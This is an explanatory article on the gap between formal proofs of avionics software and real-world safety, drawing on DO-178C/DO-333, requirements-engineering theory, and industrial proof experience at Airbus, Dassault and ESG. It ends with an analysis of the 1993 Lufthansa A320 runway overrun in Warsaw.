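# The specification gap in avionics formal methods and what it means for proofs about neural-network controllers

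## What a proof about software shows, and what it leaves open

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for showing that software has a stated property. A test runs the program on chosen inputs, whereas a proof covers every input and order of events that the mathematical description of the program allows. Aircraft manufacturers have used such proofs on some avionics, the electronic systems aboard an aircraft. Researchers are now attempting similar proofs for neural controllers, trained neural networks whose output selects or recommends an action for the vehicle.

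Aviation authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept airborne software mainly on the basis of DO-178C, a guidance document published in December 2011 together with DO-333, a supplement on when formal analysis may replace tests. DO-178C starts from requirements set by the engineers of the wider system, and a proof starts from much the same place. A proof can show that the code meets its written requirements, but people working well above the software level determine whether those requirements keep the aircraft safe.

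### From the aircraft to the code

To certify an airliner, engineers first list the failure conditions its systems could produce and sort them by severity, using the classes in the FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A catastrophic failure condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. A hazardous one would greatly reduce safety margins, overload the crew, or kill or seriously injure a small number of people other than the flight crew. The lower classes are major, minor and no safety effect. More severe conditions must be rarer. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, and each such condition must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

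*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (John Rushby, 2011) gives one explanation of the figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a rate of at most roughly 10⁻⁹ per hour. Modern fleets are much larger and fly more, but the number is still used as an aid to engineering judgement.

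Two documents from the engineering society SAE guide the work. ARP4761 covers the safety assessment, in which engineers consider what happens if a function is lost, malfunctions, or does something unintended. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems in response, for example by adding a backup. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognised ARP4754A as an acceptable method, and the current edition is SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). The assessment and the design inform each other at each level, from systems to subsystems, until engineers reach components that they don't break down further for safety. Software is one of these components. Engineers write requirements for it, and the code must meet them.

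Those requirements come in layers. Consider smoke detection in a cargo hold, with invented numbers. A system requirement might be to warn the crew within a minute of a fire starting. A high-level requirement describes what the software must do as seen from the system, such as raising the warning when two smoke sensors have both reported smoke for five seconds. Low-level requirements are the detailed design statements from which programmers write the code. Here they might be to read each sensor every 100 milliseconds, count consecutive smoke readings, and set the warning flag when two of the counts reach 50. Developers must be able to trace each layer to the one above it, and the code to the low-level requirements.

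Some software requirements don't come from any system requirement. For example, a designer who learns that the sensors give false readings just after power-up may add a requirement that the software ignore them for the first ten seconds. This is called a derived requirement, and the designer has to send it to the people doing the safety assessment, who can judge whether ignoring the sensors for that long matters.

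The amount of evidence developers must produce depends on the software level, which is based on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to.

| Software level | Worst failure condition | Tolerable frequency per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 69 |
| C | Major | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 62 |
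| D | Minor | about 10⁻³ or less | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | no limit | 0 |

An objective is a result the developers must demonstrate, for example that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones. For 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, someone other than the item's author must do the checking.

### Verification and validation

The FAA expects applicants to do both validation and verification. Validation means checking that the requirements are complete and correct, and verification means checking that the design meets them.

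In the smoke example, showing that the flag goes up whenever two counts reach 50 is verification. Finding out whether smoke from a fire in one corner of the hold will reach two sensors in time is validation. Examining the code can't answer that question; it takes someone who knows how smoke moves around in a loaded hold. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study of the research literature, notes that software validation in general depends heavily on knowledge of the field in which the system will work.

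According to the slides for Rushby's paper, safety analysis ends at the system or subsystem requirements. Below that level, except for derived requirements, the work is about correct implementation.

Formal analysis of code is therefore part of verification. It needs a formal property, which is a requirement written in mathematical notation that a tool can prove or refute. Engineers have three main ways to do this analysis.

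In theorem proving, an engineer writes the program and the property as logical formulas and constructs a proof that the program has the property. A computer checks each step of the proof. The method handles unbounded data and very general properties, but finding the proof can take a lot of work.

A model checker explores every state that a model of the system, usually a finite one, can reach and looks for a state that breaks the property. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of steps that leads to that state. However, a model can have too many states for any computer to explore.

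Abstract interpretation computes with approximations of the program's values, such as "between 0 and 100" in place of 37, so that one analysis covers every possible execution. It is largely automatic and suits questions like whether the program can ever divide by zero, but it raises false alarms when the approximation is too coarse.

For certification, the analysis must be sound, meaning it may raise false alarms but never reports a property as true when it may be false. Even a sound analysis establishes results only about the program. Drawing conclusions about the aircraft requires a further argument, whose form requirements engineering researchers worked out in the 1990s.

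### The world, the specification and the goal

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, used the turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. A small computer controls the barrier. The main goal is that entries never exceed payments. (Jackson and Zave call this the requirement, a word that aviation uses at every level.)

The computer cannot act on that goal directly. It receives a signal when a visitor pushes the barrier and another when a coin drops, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. It receives no signal when a visitor enters the zoo, and it cannot make anyone pay. A specification, in Jackson and Zave's sense, may therefore mention only events that the machine shares with its surroundings, constrain only events that the machine controls, and depend only on what has already happened.

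To get from the goal to such a specification they look for facts about the turnstile that hold whatever the software does. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so entries never outnumber pushes. Nobody can push a locked barrier, as long as the lock and unlock signals alternate properly. Hydraulic damping keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. Given all this, it is enough to keep pushes from outnumbering coins:

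entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

The turnstile mechanism guarantees the first inequality, and the software has to guarantee the second. The software must not unlock the barrier while pushes equal coins, and if the barrier is unlocked when the last coin is used up, the software must lock it within 760 milliseconds. A second goal, that the machine should not keep out anyone who has paid, adds further clauses, including one that requires the software to unlock the barrier within 250 milliseconds of a payment.

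Write E for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and G for the goal. The general relation is then

E, S ⊢ G

which reads: from E and S together, one can deduce G. Zave sums up the fuller account that the two published in 1997 by calling the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements, and Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, condensed the framework.

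A proof about the code establishes S but not the rest of the relation. The goal can still fail because an assumption about the turnstile is false or because S itself is wrong. Suppose the damper wears until visitors can push 500 milliseconds apart. Software that locks after 700 milliseconds still meets its specification, but a second visitor can enter on the same coin. Or suppose the damper is fine, but an engineer has typed 7,600 for 760 in the specification. The code provably locks within 7,600 milliseconds and every assumption about the turnstile is true, but five people can follow one paying visitor through the gate.

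A theorem prover could check the deduction from E and S to G, and would catch the mistyped number if someone had written the damping time into E. It could not check the damper itself, which someone has to time with a stopwatch and keep measuring as the mechanism ages.

The stated goal may be wrong too. The customer in Jackson and Zave's example does not want payments and entries to alternate, because teachers bring groups of children. If the developers had assumed that payments and entries must alternate, they could have derived a specification from that rule without any logical error, and a teacher would have had to pay for thirty children one at a time.

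### The specification gap

Here, a behaviour means one complete history of the software and its surroundings. A formal property, which is what a tool proves, permits some behaviours and excludes others. So does the intended property, which is what the people responsible for safety want to be true of the system in operation, whether or not anyone has written it down. The specification gap is the set of behaviours that satisfy the formal property but violate the intended one.

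An automatic cat feeder is enough to show one:

- Intended property: the cat never goes much longer than a day without food.
- Formal property: the hatch opens exactly once in every calendar day.
- A behaviour in the gap: the hatch opens at 00:01 on Monday and next at 23:59 on Tuesday.

The cat waits almost 48 hours, even though nothing has broken and the proof that the feeder has the formal property still holds. The written requirement was probably "feed the cat once a day", and whoever turned it into mathematics picked the wrong reading. An empty hopper reveals another gap, because the hatch opens on schedule but the bowl stays empty. In that case, the fault is in an assumption about the world, that food falls out when the hatch opens.

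A gap in the property does not mean the product is faulty. A feeder that opens at eight every morning with a full hopper satisfies both properties, but the owner cannot tell from the proof whether they have this feeder or one that opens at a random minute each day.

Formal properties can also be too strict and exclude acceptable behaviour. This mistake tends to come to light because the proof fails and an engineer investigates. Behaviours in the specification gap, which satisfy the properties but are unacceptable, don't make the proof fail. Engineers can't compute the full set of these behaviours, because the intended requirements may never have been written down. They find them one at a time through review or testing, and sometimes only after an incident in flight.

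### Correct software and perfect software

Rushby calls software correct if it meets its written requirements, and perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it operates. Judging whether software is perfect therefore means comparing it with what the requirements should have been. For example, a fuel management system is correct if it pumps fuel between the tanks exactly as the high-level software requirements prescribe. To be perfect, it must satisfy the system's safety analysis, under which the weight of the fuel must not unbalance the aircraft or overstress its structure, and the engines must keep getting fuel.

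Rushby takes the idea of perfection from earlier work by Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others, and uses it on a puzzle about the software levels. The levels correspond to tolerable failure rates, yet the objectives are all about correctness, and developers simply do more of them at the higher levels. It is not obvious why this should make failures rarer. Nor can testing supply the missing evidence, since demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take some 114,000 years of it. Rushby's answer is that an assessor who would never call a program perfect may still give some probability to its being so, and that this probability should rise with the amount of scrutiny. Perfect software contributes no failures, so

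P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

Aircraft certification in effect sets the last factor to 1 and relies entirely on the first, the probability of imperfection. A failure rate below 10⁻⁹ would then mean that the guidance keeps that probability to about 10⁻⁹ as well. Rushby doubts that it does. If incidents are counted as well as crashes, the failure rate of the software then in service may have been around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. The heavy testing of complete aircraft, for which developers claim no credit under the software guidance, might already bring the last factor below 10⁻³, which would put the probability of imperfection at only about 10⁻⁴. These are order-of-magnitude guesses from about 2012 about DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C.

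The first factor can be split further. Imperfect software either departs from its written requirements or meets requirements that are wrong, so

P(imperfect) ≤ P(code departs from requirements) + P(requirements are wrong)

A sound proof against a formal property that faithfully captures the requirements drives the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, which is probably much larger. Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Programming errors are scarce in that record partly because developers already spend heavily on removing them. A manufacturer who proves that its code meets the requirements might therefore save much of that expense but leave the chance of a safety failure about the same.

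## How the DO-178C formal-methods supplement deals with missing and wrong requirements

DO-333 lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, provided that both the proof and the requirements behind it meet certain conditions. Under the previous guidance, DO-178B, a manufacturer could claim credit for formal methods only as an "alternative method" and had to make its own case to the certification authority. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, reports that Airbus did this successfully for the A380, though apparently not easily.

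Joyce belonged to the subgroup that wrote the supplement for two standards bodies, RTCA in the United States and its European counterpart EUROCAE. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (2010), by four other members including Brown and Delseny, explains the draft. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the published text, which kept the draft's main points.

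### Conditions on the proof

The supplement defines a formal method as a formal analysis of a formal model. The model can represent requirements, a design, source code or the executable program, and its notation must have an exact mathematical meaning. Developers may write some requirements formally and others in ordinary language, to which the usual guidance applies.

The applicant, the company seeking approval, must justify that each analysis method is sound. Moy and Ledinot confirm that the published guidance excludes unsound tools. But Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, point out that a tool may be sound only for part of a programming language, or only for programs that compute with exact real numbers. In exact arithmetic, (x + 1) − x is always 1, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic it is 0 when x is 10²⁰, because rounding removes the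 added 1. A proof that relies on exact arithmetic can therefore be wrong about the program that runs on the aircraft.

The applicant must also describe and justify every assumption in the analysis. A typical assumption is that a sensor's readings stay within a stated range. This is a fact about equipment, like the 760 milliseconds between pushes on Jackson and Zave's turnstile.

Formal statements can also contradict each other. If one formula puts the airspeed below 100 knots and another puts it above 120, no situation satisfies both, and a prover can derive any property from them. The draft therefore told developers to resolve inconsistencies before further analysis.

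A formal model usually leaves out detail, and the omissions must not make false statements provable. In the supplement, a model is a "conservative representation" if everything true of the model is also true of the thing it represents. Joyce illustrates this with two simplified models of a power controller that has three inputs, x, y and z. Both models leave out y, and both imply that the power stays on after x until the next z, which is true of the real controller. One of them also implies that the power stays off after z until the next x. This model is not conservative, because in the real controller y can also turn the power on.

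To prove that code meets a written requirement, developers need a formula that only programs meeting the requirement can satisfy. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a guide from a company that sells verification tools, includes a sample low-level requirement that a component shall sort an array of numbers in ascending order. An engineer might formalise this as "each element of the result is no larger than the next". A procedure that overwrites the whole array with zeros satisfies that formula. A conservative version would add that the result contains the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times.

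A conservative formula closes the part of the specification gap between the mathematics and the written requirement, but not the part between the written requirement and the intended property. No one can prove that a formula is conservative relative to an English sentence, because the sentence has no exact meaning to compare it with. The supplement calls for review or analysis instead, and warns that this may be difficult if the formula is very different from the sentence. Joyce noted in 2011 that it was not entirely clear what would count as an acceptable demonstration.

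The last condition concerns compilation. Most proofs are about source code, but the aircraft runs the executable compiled from it, and a compiler bug could destroy a property that the source code has. Tests run the executable, so they check for compiler errors as well as programming errors. Developers who want credit for a source-level proof must show separately that the property still holds for the executable, which Brown and colleagues call property preservation. They can do this by analysing the compiler's output or by using a compiler that has itself been proved correct. Some testing of the executable is still mandatory.

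### How tests can expose a missing requirement

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements, not from the code. They check that every requirement has a test, then use structural coverage analysis to measure how much of the code the tests have exercised. The simplest criterion is that every statement in the program has run at least once, and the criteria get stricter at higher software levels. An FAA research report from the DO-178B period describes the analysis as a measure of how complete the tests are and as support for showing that the software has no unintended functions.

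Suppose the programmer of the smoke warning has added a few lines that shut off the ventilation in the cargo hold if the warning is on and the hold is hotter than 80 °C. No requirement mentions ventilation. The tests simulate smoke but leave the temperature at 20 °C, so these lines never run, and the coverage report lists them as unexecuted. An engineer has to find out why. Perhaps someone forgot a test, or the lines are left over from another project and should be removed. The programmer may also have had a good reason for adding them, in which case the requirement is missing. The engineer then writes it, and the safety assessors learn that the smoke software also controls the ventilation.

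According to Brown and colleagues, structural coverage analysis is meant to find shortcomings in the tests, inadequacies in the requirements, and dead or deactivated code. Dead code is there by mistake and can never run. Deactivated code, such as an option for a different aircraft, is included on purpose but isn't meant to run in the current configuration.

Coverage analysis can reveal a missing requirement only if the code contains something that the requirements don't. If nobody thought about ventilation, no code handles it, and the tests can reach 100% coverage with the requirement still missing. They can also reach full coverage when the programmer has faithfully implemented a wrong requirement.

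A proof produces no list of unexecuted lines. To prove that the warning goes on when two counts reach 50, a tool confirms that it does so on every path through the program, including the one through the ventilation lines. The proof succeeds with or without those lines. Brown and colleagues concluded that the usual coverage measures are meaningless for judging whether a formal analysis is sufficient. Joyce pointed out that without some substitute, developers might have to do almost as much testing as before.

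### The four objectives that replace structural coverage

Moy and Ledinot give the published objectives the short names cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous.

The "cover" objective requires complete coverage of each requirement. A sound proof meets it by itself, as long as the developers have verified the proof's assumptions.

Developers must demonstrate that the set of requirements is complete with respect to the intended function. The requirements must specify an output for every input condition and the input conditions for every output. Both tests appear in the draft and the published version. In the draft, developers who could not demonstrate completeness had to go back to structural coverage analysis, a fallback that Moy and Ledinot don't mention.

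"Dataflow" refers to unintended dependencies between inputs and outputs, and checking for them would reveal the ventilation code. The design has two smoke sensors as inputs and one warning flag as output, but an analysis of the code would find that a temperature reading influences a ventilation command. The developers must then add the missing requirement or remove the code.

The draft's fourth objective was to detect dead and deactivated code. In the published version, as Moy and Ledinot describe it, the target is extraneous code, meaning any code that developers can't trace to a requirement, and they must look for it by "review or analysis (other than formal)". No program can determine in every case whether a given line can ever run, so a practical formal tool treats some dead lines as possibly reachable and fails to report them. That makes it unsound for this task, and the guidance doesn't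 allow unsound tools.

Airbus combines the objectives by writing requirements that give a value for every output in every input condition, proving that the code produces those values, and using dataflow analysis to check that there are no other dependencies. Any code that can run therefore affects the results only as the requirements prescribe, so reviewers only have to look for code that can't run. As a check against the written requirements, this is stronger than tests, which try each path with only a few values.

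### A complete set of requirements with a wrong entry

To show how the completeness test works, suppose each of the two sensors in the smoke example reports smoke, reports clear air, or has failed, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. The software has two outputs, a fire warning to the crew and a message that a sensor needs repair.

| Requirement | One sensor | Other sensor | Fire warning | Repair message |
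|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | smoke | smoke | on | off |
| 2 | smoke | clear | off | off |
| 3 | clear | clear | off | off |
| 4 | smoke | failed | off | on |
| 5 | clear | failed | off | on |
| 6 | failed | failed | off | on |

Suppose the engineers forgot requirement 4 in their first version. The completeness test would find the omission, because two of the nine combinations (smoke and failed, failed and smoke) would have no specified output. An engineer then adds the row and copies the outputs from requirement 5. The set now passes, because every combination falls under exactly one requirement, every requirement gives a value for both outputs, and the table specifies when each output is on and when it is off.

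But requirement 4 is wrong. If one sensor fails in flight and a fire then starts, the other sensor reports smoke and the crew gets a repair message instead of a fire warning. Changing the cell for this case to "on" would give them the warning, and the table would still pass the test.

The test depends very little on what the cells contain. The twelve output cells can be filled in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, and 3,844 of these pass in both directions because each output is on in at least one row and off in at least one other. The wrong table can also meet the other objectives if a programmer implements requirement 4 as written, a prover confirms that the code complies, the dataflow matches the design, and there is no extraneous code.

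Moy and Ledinot describe a procedure in which tools check that the cases cover all inputs without overlapping and that each case mentions every output. A person then reviews the result. The reviewer might well notice requirement 4, but only by thinking about fires and failed sensors.

The completeness test also covers only the inputs listed in the table. In the original example, the sensors gave false readings just after power-up. The table has no column for the time since power-up, so the test can't show that the requirements omit it.

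Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a formally verified requirement is completely covered, but there is no guarantee that developers haven't forgotten another one. Moy and Ledinot agree that formal methods can't solve the general problem of detecting all missing requirements.

The draft's second limit concerns derived requirements. Formal methods can't show that a derived requirement is correctly defined or has a reason to exist, so people must review it. For example, a prover can confirm that the software meets the derived requirement to ignore the smoke sensors for ten seconds after power-up. But if the unit restarts whenever the aircraft switches from one generator to another, an electrical fault could both start a fire and disable the smoke warning for ten seconds. A reviewer has to know the electrical system as well as the requirement to see this.

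### What Airbus and Dassault have proved

Airbus began to move formal tools from research into its avionics teams in 2001. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes a method the company calls unit proof, which it had used since 2002. An engineer writes the low-level requirements of each function as formulas about what must hold before and after the function runs, along with the permitted data flows. A programmer writes the function in C. Caveat, a theorem-proving tool for C programs, then tries to prove that the function meets its formulas, and an engineer analyses the results.

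Unit proof has replaced unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. The high-level requirements remained in ordinary language, and Airbus tested the integrated software against them.

These tests matter because unit proof checks each function separately. Souyris and colleagues note that it doesn't cover errors caused by calling a function on a wrong assumption about what it does. For example, a function might return a temperature in tenths of a degree to a caller that treats it as whole degrees, and both can still satisfy their own low-level requirements. In 2009 Airbus was still developing proofs for groups of functions, which would catch some of these errors.

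Airbus also used two analysers on executable code for certification. One, aiT, computes an upper bound on the time a task can take, and the other, Stackanalyzer, computes an upper bound on the memory its stack can use. If aiT shows that a task always finishes within 8 milliseconds, the task meets a limit of 10, but someone still has to work out whether 10 milliseconds is fast enough to control the aircraft.

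For run-time errors such as division by zero, the property to be proved comes mostly from the rules of the C language, so nobody has to write it for each program. In 2009, Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, could handle control programs of 500,000 lines with almost no false alarms, but Airbus was still validating it for future use. By 2018, it was part of the process that Airbus was introducing on all new avionics software projects (Brahmi, Delmas et al., *Formalise to automate*, 2018).

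In that process, engineers write the software architecture and all low-level requirements in formal languages, then choose proof or unit testing for each function. Joyce had reported that the subgroup considered it practical to establish coverage of a software component by proof or by tests, but not by a combination. Airbus does not combine the two within a function. A configuration file records which functions the team proves, and the others must meet the usual structural coverage criterion. A proof tool checks the formal requirements for completeness, even for functions that the team tests instead of proving.

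Before this change, Airbus typically wrote its low-level requirements as informal pseudo-code, which sketches a program in a mixture of code and ordinary language. AdaCore's guide advises against this because a requirement is a property to verify, not the code itself. If the requirement sketches the algorithm, a mistake in the algorithm will probably be in the requirement too, and the code can be proved to meet the requirement despite the mistake.

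The tools in the Airbus process also verify some of each other's assumptions, as Urban and Miné explain. Airbus now does unit proofs with Frama-C, an open-source toolbox for analysing C programs. These proofs assume that the program has no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows, and Astrée checks this assumption. The compiler, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of source code that has no undefined behaviour. Astrée's results support that condition too, and compiling with CompCert means that the results of both tools also hold for the executable. These checks don't cover assumptions about physical equipment, such as the range of a sensor.

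Published figures on cost are sparse. Brahmi and colleagues put verification at about 70% of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software, and give a 75% cut in the cost of design and unit verification as the goal of the new process. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier, but they give no number. In the work that Urban and Miné review, solvers handled 95% of the proof obligations automatically. (Proof obligations are the individual statements that a tool must prove to establish a property.)

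Moy and Ledinot give more detail on Dassault-Aviation, the French maker of Falcon business jets. Since 2004, a group there has used formal verification experimentally on flight control software to show that abnormal inputs can't break it. The software units average about 50,000 lines of C, which a tool generates from a graphical model. Engineers state a few hundred assertions on the model, mostly ranges within which a value must stay. Frama-C proves about 85% of them by abstract interpretation, and the team proves the rest with its theorem-proving tools.

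Dassault previously had engineers check the assertions by hand, which took about a person-month per release. Setting up the automated analysis takes about as long, so it saves no time on the first release but about a person-month on each later one. People still review whether the set of assertions is complete.

### Four functions from a helicopter sensor

*An experimental Study using ACSL and Frama-C* (Dordowsky, 2015) shows in more detail what happens when engineers turn low-level requirements into formulas. ESG, a company in Munich, had built a sensor for a pilot assistance system in a military helicopter, and the German military authority had accepted the sensor's control software at Level D. Dordowsky took four functions that monitor the sensor's temperature, rewrote their requirements in ACSL, an annotation language for C, and tried to prove with Frama-C that the existing code met them.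 ESG did not use the experiment for certification.

For three of the functions, Frama-C generated 265 proof obligations and proved 243. Of the rest, fifteen timed out and seven ended without a result. The fourth function reads the hardware through non-standard C, which the tool couldn't process. Even for these simple functions, the annotations that guide the prover were about as long as the code or longer. Dordowsky recommended the method only for the parts of highly critical software that need extra scrutiny.

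The work exposed several flaws in the written requirements. The software compares two temperature sensors and tolerates a few consecutive discrepancies before it reports an error. The requirements were inaccurate about how many it tolerates and ambiguous about which temperature it should report once the discrepancy is permanent. The code was correct in both cases.

Another flaw was of the kind the completeness objective is meant to catch. One function sets a status variable that records whether the sensor is too hot or too cold, but the requirements didn't specify its value in every case. Everyone assumed the status would stay the same in the remaining cases, and in the actual code it does. But a different program could have set it to any value in those cases and still met the requirements. Dordowsky notes that neither the method nor the notation prevents such omissions, and cites the section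 of the published DO-333 that requires developers to specify input conditions for all outputs.

A proof involving the same status variable failed. The software is required to set the status to "too cold" when the temperature is below the minimum. Frama-C could not prove this because the code records a new status only if the current one is "idle". Dordowsky changed the formula to fit the code by adding the condition that the status is idle, and the proof then succeeded. A failed proof shows that the code and the formula disagree, but not which of them is right. Whether the system must also register the cold when it has already recorded another status depends on the sensor and how it is used.

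The corrected formula, as Dordowsky prints it, has a gap. In an ACSL postcondition, the status variable stands for its value after the function has run, unless the engineer marks it as the old value. Dordowsky marks old values in other formulas but not in the added condition. Taken literally, the formula means that if the sensor is too cold and the status is idle afterwards, then the status is "too cold" afterwards. The status can't be both, so when the sensor is too cold, the formula only requires that the status is not idle afterwards, and a function that recorded "too hot" would satisfy it.

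This may be only a slip in the printed paper. However, code that sets the status correctly satisfies both the printed formula and the one Dordowsky presumably meant, so a successful proof doesn't show which of the two the engineer wrote.

### How much experience this amounts to

Most of the properties in these projects came from low in the chain from the aircraft to the code, and none was a high-level requirement.

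| Work | Source of the property | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus, unit proof | low-level requirements of single functions | replaces some unit tests |
| Airbus, timing and stack analysis | limits on time and memory | certification evidence |
| Airbus, run-time errors | mainly the rules of C | in validation in 2009, part of the process by 2018 |
| Dassault, robustness | assertions on the design model | experimental |
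| ESG, temperature monitoring | low-level requirements of single functions | study without certification credit |

NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which Boeing and Rockwell Collins prepared under a 2012 contract, applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system. NASA presents it as an illustration for applicants and authorities, not a complete certification effort, so it adds nothing to the operating record.

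None of these accounts reports a failure in service traced to a wrong property in proved software, but this is weak evidence that such failures are rare. The industrial accounts come mainly from the developers and deal with methods and costs. They don't give the number of functions proved, the hours flown with them, or the number of wrong properties discovered later. Even if proved functions had flown for 10⁷ hours without such a failure, that would show only that the rate was below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 95% confidence, which is 300 times the 10⁻⁹ per hour allowed for catastrophic failure conditions.

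It would also be hard to tell what to credit, because Airbus tested its integrated software against the high-level requirements, and those tests may have caught wrong low-level requirements before the aircraft entered service.

Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B was introduced in 1992. Most of the software in that period had been tested rather than proved, and their statement doesn't cover deaths that resulted from faulty requirements.

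## Aircraft software that did what its requirements said, and failed

Manufacturers rarely publish records of software defects, so most public evidence about faulty requirements comes from accident and incident investigations. Outsiders can sometimes use these to work out what a program did, what its designers had asked for, and what would have kept the aircraft safe.

### The evidence behind Rushby's claim

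The claim that essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements dates from October 2011, and Rushby kept it in a revision of July 2012. Apart from anecdotes, the paper cites reports on four events and points to a longer list:

- an in-flight upset of a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005
- an incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005
- a sudden pitch-down of a Qantas Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008
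- a Boeing 747 whose leading-edge slats retracted during take-off from Johannesburg in 2009

Slats are panels at the front of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. The 747 retracted them because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched.

Rushby suspects the weak point is the step from system requirements to high-level software requirements. DO-178B already required evidence that the high-level software requirements complied with the system requirements, so if Rushby is right, that evidence was not good enough.

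Four incidents and a longer list are weak evidence for "essentially all". "Improper" is also easy to apply in hindsight, since after almost any failure someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it. An investigator needs the written requirement and a line of code that departs from it to call the same failure a coding error, and outsiders seldom see either.

A later survey for the FAA supports part of the claim. *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) reviewed twelve published cases in which a fault in one system spread to others. Typically, the components downstream of the fault reacted to bad data as their designers had intended. Each met its own requirements, which implies that the requirements were incomplete, so verifying the components against them under DO-178C could not have helped.

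This confirms that the mechanism exists, but doesn't show how common it is. Wilkinson and colleagues chose cases that showed integration problems, so the proportion with incomplete requirements was bound to be high. All four of Rushby's events are also among the twelve, so the survey is only partly new evidence.

### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. The official account is the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), which a research group at the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed.

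An A320 uses ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes to slow down after landing. The spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wing and destroy its lift, so the aircraft's weight presses on the wheels. The reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Deploying either in flight would be dangerous, so automatic systems kept them locked until sensors indicated a landing, and the crew could not override the lock.

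Let C_left and C_right mean that the shock absorber on that main landing gear is compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each side. Let w_left and w_right be the wheel speeds in knots. The conditions in the report are then

spoilers extend ⇔ selected ∧ [(C_left ∧ C_right) ∨ (w_left > 72 ∧ w_right > 72)]

reversers deploy ⇔ selected ∧ C_left ∧ C_right

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ⇔ means "exactly when". (The wheel brakes had a condition of their own, on which the report is inconsistent. Its narrative gives a wheel speed of 72 knots, but its description of the system gives 80% of a reference speed that a computer works out.)

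The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and were flying about 20 knots faster than normal, as their airline's manual allowed. They also had a tailwind, and they banked to the right to counter a crosswind. The flight recorder gives the sequence:

| Time | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event | Spoiler condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
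| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | right main gear touches down | false |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | nose gear touches down | false |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | pilot selects full reverse thrust | false |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | left main gear touches down | true |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | spoilers fully extended | true |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | full reverse thrust | true |
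| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | aircraft leaves the runway | true |

For nine seconds the pilots believed they had landed, but the software's landing condition was false. The left shock absorber was not compressed, and the left wheels were not turning fast enough to meet the condition the other way. Compressing both shock absorbers takes a combined load of 12,600 kg, so the wings could support at most about four-fifths of the aircraft's 58,884 kg. At 150 knots of airspeed they were supporting more than that, and the aircraft's bank put the remaining load on the right side.

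In Jackson and Zave's terms, the designers had two goals. The spoilers must never extend in flight, and they must extend promptly after a landing. Each goal needs its own assumption about the world:

- In flight, the shock absorbers are never both compressed and the wheels never both turn faster than 72 knots.
- Soon after touchdown, one of these two things happens.

The first assumption held at Warsaw, and the second failed.

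A proof that the code agrees with the formula would have succeeded. The spoiler logic has five yes-or-no inputs: whether the crew has selected the spoilers, whether each shock absorber is compressed, and whether each wheel is above 72 knots. That makes 32 combinations, which a tool could check in an instant. The formula extends the spoilers in seven of them. The Warsaw combination is one of the other 25, so the correct output under the formula is to keep the spoilers down. The formula would also pass the completeness test in DO-333, because it gives an output for every combination of inputs.

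If the formula required only one compressed shock absorber, the spoilers could have extended at 770 m. But they could also extend when one wheel briefly touches the runway and the pilot decides to climb away. Choosing between these risks requires both logic and knowledge of how aircraft land in crosswinds and how often pilots abandon a landing.

The Warsaw commission named the crew's decisions, not the logic, as the main cause, because the tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. It gave second place to the design of the braking systems and the operations manual's lack of information about longer landing distances.

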